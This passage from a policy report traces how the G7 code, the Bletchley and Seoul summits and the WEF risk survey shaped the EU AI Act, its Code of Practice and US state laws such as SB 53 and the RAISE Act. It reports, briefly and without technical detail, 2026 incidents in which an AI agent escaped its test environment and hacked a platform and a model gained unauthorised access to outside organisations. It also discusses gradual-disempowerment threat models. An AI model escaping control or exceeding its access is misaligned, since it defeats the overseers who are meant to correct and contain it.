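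A respondent who fears loss of control of AI can record this only under "adverse outcomes of AI", where the score is averaged with those of people thinking about chatbots that give bad advice. If respondents put AI's present harms under the headings that fit them best, the risks left under AI would be mostly distant and speculative, which would produce a low rank at two years and a high one at ten. Nobody can check this from the published figures, because the Forum did not ask respondents which consequences of AI they had in mind.

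The Forum also sets the agenda by choosing which risks respondents can rank, although respondents can suggest additions. It added misinformation in its 2022–23 survey, so no earlier edition could have ranked it first. The Forum could list loss of control, or misaligned AI, as a separate risk in the same way. Until then, the ranking cannot show whether the Forum's experts fear loss of control more or less than deepfakes.

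### "AI at large"

The 2026 edition also has a chapter called "AI at large", one of six that examine a theme in depth. In it, the World Economic Forum describes how AI could go wrong over the next ten years, grouping the risks under jobs, purpose and war.

On jobs, the staff give two forecasts. In the hopeful one, from the Forum's own research, employers create 170 million jobs by 2030 and cut 92 million. In the darker one, AI removes up to half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years and pushes unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The staff describe the second forecast only as "a more negative view" and don't say who made it. Their endnote cites an Axios article from May 2025, in which the forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Readers who knew that it came from a firm that sells the technology might trust it less, or they might take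 it more seriously.

The part on human purpose covers what happens to people after that. The staff worry that a generation living on state payments could lose its sense of meaning, that students could stop learning to think critically, and that deepfakes could make it impossible to agree on basic facts. They also mention pollution and heavy water use by data centres. The part on war is the most concrete. In its example, an automated warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, the other side's system responds, and a conflict starts before any leader can intervene. The staff also say small groups might use AI to design biological weapons.

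The Forum's staff deliberately put loss of control at the end of the part, in two paragraphs. They call it the "ultimate threat to societies", which is stronger language than governments used at Bletchley. In their scenario, companies, governments and armies hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply, and after ten years people have little influence left over the economy, culture or the state. This differs from the danger discussed at Bletchley because no system has to disobey anyone. The staff add that developers who use AI to build AI may stop understanding their own systems.

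This idea came from researchers, not from companies. The endnote cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others. Its subtitle includes the phrase "systemic existential risks". The Forum's staff kept the argument but dropped the word "existential", which they use for environmental risks in the same report.

If the danger is an AI system that resists its overseers, a government can require tests before release and a reliable way to shut the system down. Those measures would do little against a gradual handover in which every system works as intended. Preventing that would require a decision to keep some tasks in human hands, and somebody would have to forgo the savings from automating them.

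In the chapter, the staff ask governments and businesses to pay for retraining, support people who lose their jobs, watch labour markets more closely, invest in public digital infrastructure and teach the public about AI. They also want countries to agree on minimum standards of safety and transparency, especially for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. They compare the cooperation this would require to cooperation on nuclear and biological weapons. They propose no tests of frontier models, no limits on using AI to develop AI and no power to stop a developer. Governments and employers would bear most of the cost of the recommendations, and the companies that build the models would bear little of it.

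"AI at large" partly supports the charge that such venues avoid the alignment problem, since it mentions loss of control but proposes no remedy. There is also some support for the opposite charge, that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The Forum's 2024 list of AI dangers included bias in systems used by businesses and states, and the 2025 edition discussed biased algorithms at some length, but in "AI at large" bias appears mainly as a fault in military data. The chapter also gives less space to the concentration of AI in a few companies, a leading theme in 2024, though the staff still warn that the owners of AI could take most of the gains. Mass unemployment, which gets the most space, fits neither charge because it is not yet a documented harm on the scale described, nor is it a catastrophe in the sense of mass death.

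### Whether governments used the ranking

The report circulates among officials. The European Commission hosts a copy on a website for its development work, a French ministry's library lists the 2026 edition in its catalogue, and the Forum thanked a Commission official, Iliyana Tsanova, among other chief risk officers. None of this shows that anyone changed a policy because of the report.

Governments acted on misinformation before the Forum ranked it as a top risk. The Commission proposed the EU's rules on labelling deepfakes and its ban on manipulative AI in April 2021, before misinformation was on the Forum's list. The G7 governments named disinformation as their chief worry about generative AI in the summer of 2023, and the Forum's respondents first ranked it top in the January 2024 edition. The most likely explanation is that officials and the Forum's experts were reacting to the same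 events, and one in ten respondents works for a government.

A ranking is also difficult to trace into a law, because it contains no clause that a legislator could copy. The only good evidence would be a drafter or minister naming it as a reason. Even that would show little, because the survey's heading for AI is so broad that a minister could cite its 5th place equally well to support tests of frontier models, a retraining fund or a ban on autonomous weapons.

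## What reached law in the European Union, 2023 to 2026

EU legislators copied some clauses from the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, whereas a survey ranking has no clauses to copy. In autumn 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were negotiating the final text of the AI Act with the Commission's help. The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October, the governments at Bletchley agreed their declaration on 1 November, and the EU negotiators reached a deal in early December. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

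### The wording of Recital 110

The borrowed passages are in Recital 110, which covers the dangers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. The legislators first describe dangers in their own words, such as major accidents, harm to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. They then list eight risks that "international approaches have so far identified", without naming the approaches. The first risk comes from the Bletchley Declaration, and the other seven are the seven risks in the G7 code, in the same order.

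| Risk in Recital 110 | Source | What the EU legislators changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse, or unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | Nothing |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | G7 code | Dropped "non-state actors" |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | G7 code | Dropped the reminder that these can also help defenders |
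| Models that use tools, control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure | G7 code | Dropped the heading "Risks to health and/or Safety" |
| Models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models | G7 code | Nothing |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | G7 code | Dropped breaches of law, including on data protection |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy, as threats to democratic values and human rights | G7 code | Changed the word order |
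| A chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community | G7 code | Nothing |

In the EU law, the item on chain reactions matches the G7 code for 31 consecutive words, and the item on control matches the Bletchley Declaration for 15. Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. The law repeats the G7 code's missing comma in "design acquisition" and its odd phrase "an entire domain activity". It also contains a new mistake. The G7 code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable" the discovery of vulnerabilities. The EU legislators reordered the clause and dropped "which", so the law refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery". Somebody evidently edited the G7 text line by line.

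Some of this wording is older than the G7 code. It comes from the White House pledges that seven American companies made in July 2023, and it was in a European statute less than a year later.

The EU was itself a party to these "international approaches", since it takes part in the G7 and signed the Bletchley Declaration. In *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the European Commission noted that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had subscribed to the G7 leaders' statement, and said that the code would "complement" the binding rules legislators were finalising. Commission officials therefore contributed to both the code and the rules, and each may have influenced the other. The G7 governments asked companies to address "in particular systemic risks", and the EU had already used the term "systemic risks" in its 2022 law on large online platforms.

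### What a recital can and cannot do

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, followed by articles, which contain the rules. No regulator can fine a company for breaching a recital. When an article is unclear, courts and regulators use the recitals to interpret it, but they cannot use them to override an article or create a duty that no article contains.

A developer might refuse to test whether its model can copy itself onto other computers, arguing that this has never harmed anyone and so is not a "systemic risk". The articles require developers to assess systemic risks but do not mention self-copying models. The regulator could cite Recital 110, and the developer would have to explain why legislators had put the subject there. The G7 wording therefore has some legal use, though less than if legislators had put it in an article. Legislators also used mild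 language, writing only of a need to "pay attention" to the risks.

### The duties that bind

The articles divide developers by the capability of their models. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose systemic risk have further duties. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. The Commission can also add models trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Neither the G7 text nor the Bletchley text gave a number, so the threshold did not come from either. The Commission is reviewing it, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

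Article 55 gives these developers four duties. They must test their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The G7 code covers the same four subjects, but this is weak evidence of influence because almost any safety regulator would start with tests, incident reports and security.

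The legislators defined a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Discrimination violates a fundamental right, but it is hardly specific to the most capable models, because a simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate too. The binding definition therefore gives a developer a good argument for leaving bias out, even though the recital lists it among the risks to watch.

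Among the articles, Article 56 shows the forums' influence most clearly. Under it, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice on these duties, "taking into account international approaches". Developers can show compliance by following an approved code, and otherwise must prove it some other way. Article 56 gives the G7 and the summits a lasting way to influence EU rules, because drafters must consider what these forums produce, though they don't have to adopt any of it.

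### What members of Parliament told CSIS

Matching words show that somebody copied but don't explain why. The best testimony is in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, which Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in early 2024, a few months after the deal. Members of the European Parliament who had helped draft the Act told them that some sections were "directly inspired" by the G7 code. They quote the clause on codes of practice and international approaches as an example. They call it Article 52, but it became Article 56 when legislators renumbered the Act before publishing it. Algolia's *Article 52a*, a copy of an earlier text, contains the 10^25 threshold rule now in Article 51.

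The members also called the G7 code the best starting point for the EU's own codes of practice, and supported developing it until companies that followed it would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators would assume they had met the EU's requirements. The AI Office instead had experts write a new code.

Japan's government funded the CSIS work and, having chaired the G7 in 2023, had an interest in hearing that the code had shaped European law. Allen and Adamson do not name the members or say how many they interviewed. They also spell out GPAI as the Global Partnership on AI, when in the Act it stands for general-purpose AI, so they may not have read the Act closely. The members may have liked to present the Act as part of an international consensus, since critics were calling it a European peculiarity. But their claim is modest, and the wording of Recital 110 and Article 56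 supports it.

### Whether the rules would have come anyway

The EU would very likely have adopted some rules for general-purpose models without the G7 or the Bletchley summit. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover such models, but in December 2022 the Council adopted a position that would have extended the requirements for high-risk uses to "general purpose AI systems" once the Commission had worked out the details. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a week earlier, so officials must have begun the work before then. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of "foundation models", a similar category, including a duty to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

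The Parliament's list did not include weapons or self-copying models. The members asked for appropriate levels of "corrigibility", alignment researchers' word for how readily people can correct an AI system, but did not define it. Von der Leyen had quoted the company chiefs' statement on extinction in her State of the Union speech in September 2023, seven weeks before Bletchley, so some concern about catastrophe had already reached Brussels. The forums supplied a more specific list of dangers that governments had already approved when the negotiators needed one.

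The most contested question was whether the duties should be binding. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with model cards, which are short public descriptions of what a model can do. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules for such models. Researchers and campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the Asilomar principles, lobbied for them.

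In the compromise, the Parliament got binding duties for the most capable models, and the three governments got codes of practice, which neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed before. This complicates the account that members of Parliament gave CSIS, because Article 56 reflects the three governments' position as well as the Hiroshima code. All three governments belong to the G7 and had approved its voluntary Hiroshima code only weeks earlier, so they may have had it in mind.

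The November dispute is good evidence for the claim that companies steer governments away from rules on catastrophic risk. Two developers opposed binding duties that would have applied to them, and governments adopted much of their argument. But the developers lobbied through national governments rather than a forum, and they only partly succeeded.

### The Code of Practice

The binding duties are too general for a developer to work out from them which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills this gap. The European Parliament's research service describes it as a non-binding document on how developers can meet their obligations (EPRS, 2025).

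The drafting was itself a kind of multistakeholder forum, and the Commission controlled who could take part. The AI Office invited companies, academics and civil society groups, received 427 submissions, and opened the process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 people attending online. It appointed 13 unpaid experts to lead the work, most of them from institutions outside the EU. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific assessment commissioned at Bletchley, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. The experts wrote the text and did not need the participants to agree, so no single group could remove a passage as industry members had removed "red lines" in 2019. But developers had better access than others, because they had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had large meetings where few could speak.

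After three public drafts, the experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the third, which applies only to models with systemic risk, the experts name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
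- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists subjects they could consider. The eight risks in Recital 110 therefore received very different treatment.

| Risk in Recital 110 | Place in the Code of Practice |
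|---|---|
| Issues of control and alignment | Named, as loss of control |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Named |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Named |
| Interference with critical infrastructure | Covered under cyber offence, otherwise a subject to consider |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Covered under loss of control |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | A subject to consider |
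| Disinformation and harm to privacy | Disinformation partly covered under harmful manipulation, privacy a subject to consider |
| A chain reaction affecting a city, field or community | Not named |

Loss of control gained more legal recognition than any other risk. At Bletchley, governments kept the phrase "issues of control" vague. Loss of control has since become a defined risk that developers of the most capable models have to test for, along with warning signs such as deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. This is the strongest evidence in Europe against the criticism that forums steer governments away from alignment.

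The experts downgraded discrimination more than any other risk over successive drafts. In November 2024 they listed six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By March 2025 they had cut the compulsory list to the present four. They kept some of the concern about automated research under loss of control, but made discrimination optional.

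The drafters may have acted under pressure from companies, or because discrimination fits badly into a definition limited to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The experts could help to settle this, but they signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030. Critics who say that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms can cite the change as evidence. Others can defend it as a sensible division of labour, because the Act also deals with discrimination through its rules on high-risk uses.

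The chapter also gave legal weight to the promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories must write a safety framework, set levels of risk in advance, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Each company sets most of its own levels, as they did in Seoul, but the AI Office can now ask for its reasoning. Some of this may have come directly from the companies, several of which had such frameworks before Seoul. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* credited both international approaches and "industry best practice".

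By August 2025, 26 companies had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Critics expect companies that talk about catastrophe to accept rules on distant dangers and resist rules on present ones. xAI's choice fits that pattern, but Meta's refusal and the full signatures of xAI's competitors do not.

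The Commission has said that it will trust signatories of the Code more and check mainly whether they keep to it, while other developers can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also count a company's compliance with the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

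It began to use them within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Copyright is a present concern that the G7 governments had treated more gently than weapons.

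Loss of control became a practical question for the regulators. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes two incidents from that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

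Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies but said one topic was security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and a laboratory test may fall under that exception. But Article 55 also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem "from the development" of a model. The outcome may depend on whether these models, or versions of them, were already on the market. Recital 110 could help the Commission argue that escape from control is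 a systemic risk, but it cannot settle whether the law applies before a model's release.

The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. As of 24 November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and an appeal by civil society groups for full enforcement.

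### The delay for high-risk uses

The rules on present harms made uneven progress. Bans on eight practices took effect in February 2025, before any rule on general-purpose models, and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the banned practices, which include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. The larger body of rules, on high-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit and policing, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models.

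The high-risk rules did not apply on 2 August 2026 as planned. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It wanted to delay the rules until the technical standards for complying with them were ready. Legislators set fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council followed on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

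| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

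If a biased program rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant will have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and equal treatment. The largest developers, however, already have to assess whether their models could escape control. This undermines the defence of the Code of Practice as part of a division of labour, because the Act's provisions meant to deal with discrimination do not yet apply. As critics of the forums predicted, enforcement is coming earlier for catastrophic risks than for most present ones.

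The forums probably did not cause the delay, however, since none of the texts that the legislators had copied recommends one. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) reports that supporters of the omnibus spoke of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo, a legal critic, thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies and that the omnibus merely bought time. The number of firms affected may also explain the difference. The high-risk rules apply to banks, employers, schools and manufacturers across Europe, while the systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. European governments could therefore please many more of their own companies by postponing the high-risk rules.

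Legislators also moved quickly on a present harm when the victims were easy to see. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026, under a different law, after sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there. The omnibus that postponed the rules on hiring software also banned tools for making such images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over five months after the Council approved the omnibus.

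## What reached law in the United States, Japan and South Korea, 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed the first binding American rules on frontier models on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code. His officials turned some of the pledges that companies had made in July into a legal duty to report, which lasted less than 15 months. State legislators then took up the subject, and companies that had signed voluntary pledges disagreed about how much of those pledges the states should enforce.

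### The executive order of October 2023

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. The reports had to cover training plans, who held a model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of any red-team tests it ran. These duties correspond to the July pledges on sharing information, securing weights and testing, but the order did not require companies to run tests.

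Until the government published its own guidance on testing, companies had to report results in four areas: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves. The order kept the first four areas of the companies' July list in the same sequence, but narrowed the first to biological weapons and dropped the fifth, societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Biden discussed discrimination at length elsewhere in the order, but mostly in instructions to federal agencies. Catastrophic risks seem to have displaced a present harm when the pledge became binding. The choice of legal basis may explain the omission equally well, because a national defence law suits rules on weapons better than rules on hiring software.

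The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. CSIS noted that biosecurity was one of the few subjects on which the long order was specific. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order named loss of control more clearly than the Bletchley Declaration did two days later. Its examples of dangerous capabilities included "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

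Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's 10^26 threshold reappeared in California and New York legislation, in South Korea's rules and in a bill before Congress. The shared number is good evidence of copying, because the EU's choice of 10^25 would have been just as reasonable.

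### SB 1047 and the companies that had signed pledges

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so the promises companies made there cannot have inspired it. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the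 cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

In Seoul, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks low enough. SB 1047 would have let a court judge a similar question, and the companies split over the bill.

- OpenAI opposed the bill. It told Wiener that the federal government should regulate these risks and that a state law could drive engineers out of California.
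- Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta objected that developers who publish their model weights would answer for what other people did with them.
- Anthropic withheld its support and asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted several of these. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which stopped short of an endorsement.
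- Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed in Seoul, said California should probably pass the bill.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some that opposed the bill, signed a letter in favour of it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it selected models by cost and size, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That month he also signed laws requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and large providers to help people identify AI-generated content. California adopted rules on present concerns but rejected a bill on catastrophic risks, as we would expect if companies steer governments away from such risks.

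It is less certain how much the lobbying mattered. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* attributes the veto to the lobbying, and the companies did lobby hard. But Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and some academics also opposed the bill, and the governor had his own reasons for caution because his state has an AI industry. In any case, the companies lobbied him and legislators directly, and no forum played a visible part.

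### SB 53 and the Seoul promises

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts led by academics to recommend principles for frontier models. The legislators cite the group in the opening findings of SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the legislature's "weaker sequel" to the earlier bill.

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

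- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The legal definition therefore covers loss of control only when it could lead to deaths or damage on this scale. The reporting rules have a similar limit. Developers must tell the state about a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and about a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so under these rules OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agent had deceived the company.

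SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report with each new model. Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The table compares this duty with the eight clauses that companies signed in Seoul.

| Seoul promise, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Describe how assessments are reviewed before release or extensive internal use |
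| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how thresholds are defined and assessed |
| III. Explain the safeguards | Describe the safeguards |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk cannot be kept below the threshold | No equivalent |
| V. Keep improving the methods | Review the framework yearly and justify any material change in public within 30 days |
| VI. Assign staff and resources | Describe internal governance |
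| VII. Inform the public, except about sensitive matters | Publish the framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions for trade secrets and security |
| VIII. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge risks | Describe how third parties are used |

California made almost all of the Seoul text binding, but not the promise to stop. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the attorney general can enforce a written commitment to halt at a certain level of danger. A company that has written only that it "may consider" a pause faces little risk of a fine. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, although it also forbids materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

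The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules, while the EU's rules on general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The publicity of a court case may deter a large developer more than the fine.

California's legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently enough. They did not mention the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before that summit, so California would probably have had a model to copy without it. The summit's most likely contribution was to spread the practice to firms such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which made it easier to call frameworks an industry standard.

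Companies resisted less this time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's Code of Practice as complying with California's rules. The legislators made a narrower exception, letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard only in place of its own incident-reporting rules.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill it passed, like SB 1047, barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations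 "without adequate specificity". In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

The amended act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, closely follows SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislators adopted California's revenue test of $500 million and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. They strengthened the act in one respect by adopting California's definition of critical harm, which has a separate entry for a model that evades control. The original definition covered weapons and crimes that an AI system commits without human involvement, but had no such entry. New York also kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72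 hours instead of California's 15 days. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Legislators in New York and California voted for a binding version of Seoul's fourth clause, but in each state the governor removed it after companies objected. This is the clearest American evidence for the charge that companies resist binding versions of their own promises.

The two laws cover almost none of what the forums' critics call present harms. The definition of catastrophic risk does not include discrimination, privacy or disinformation, so legislators who want to regulate them have to pass other laws.

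### The campaign against state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies have sought it for AI since at least March 2025, when OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI bills. The proposal would in effect have replaced binding policy with a voluntary commitment.

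That spring the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei argued publicly that it was too blunt. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later. But in Utah, a Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

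The industry mainly argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow AI adoption. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that pre-empting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The bill count supports the complaint about a patchwork better than the budget estimate, which depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier models, so the patchwork is mainly a problem for companies that use AI in hiring, health or advertising.

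Opponents of pre-emption argue that Congress has repeatedly failed to regulate technology and that states have filled the gap. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said the bill would turn the states' minimum standards "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed pre-emption. Trahan's office wrote that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft copied California's thresholds of more than 50 people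 dead or injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

Companies and their investors have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, has backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

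Anthropic's position has not always pleased safety campaigners. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evasion of its developer's controls. Developers could pay the evaluators who tested their models, and some state laws would lapse.

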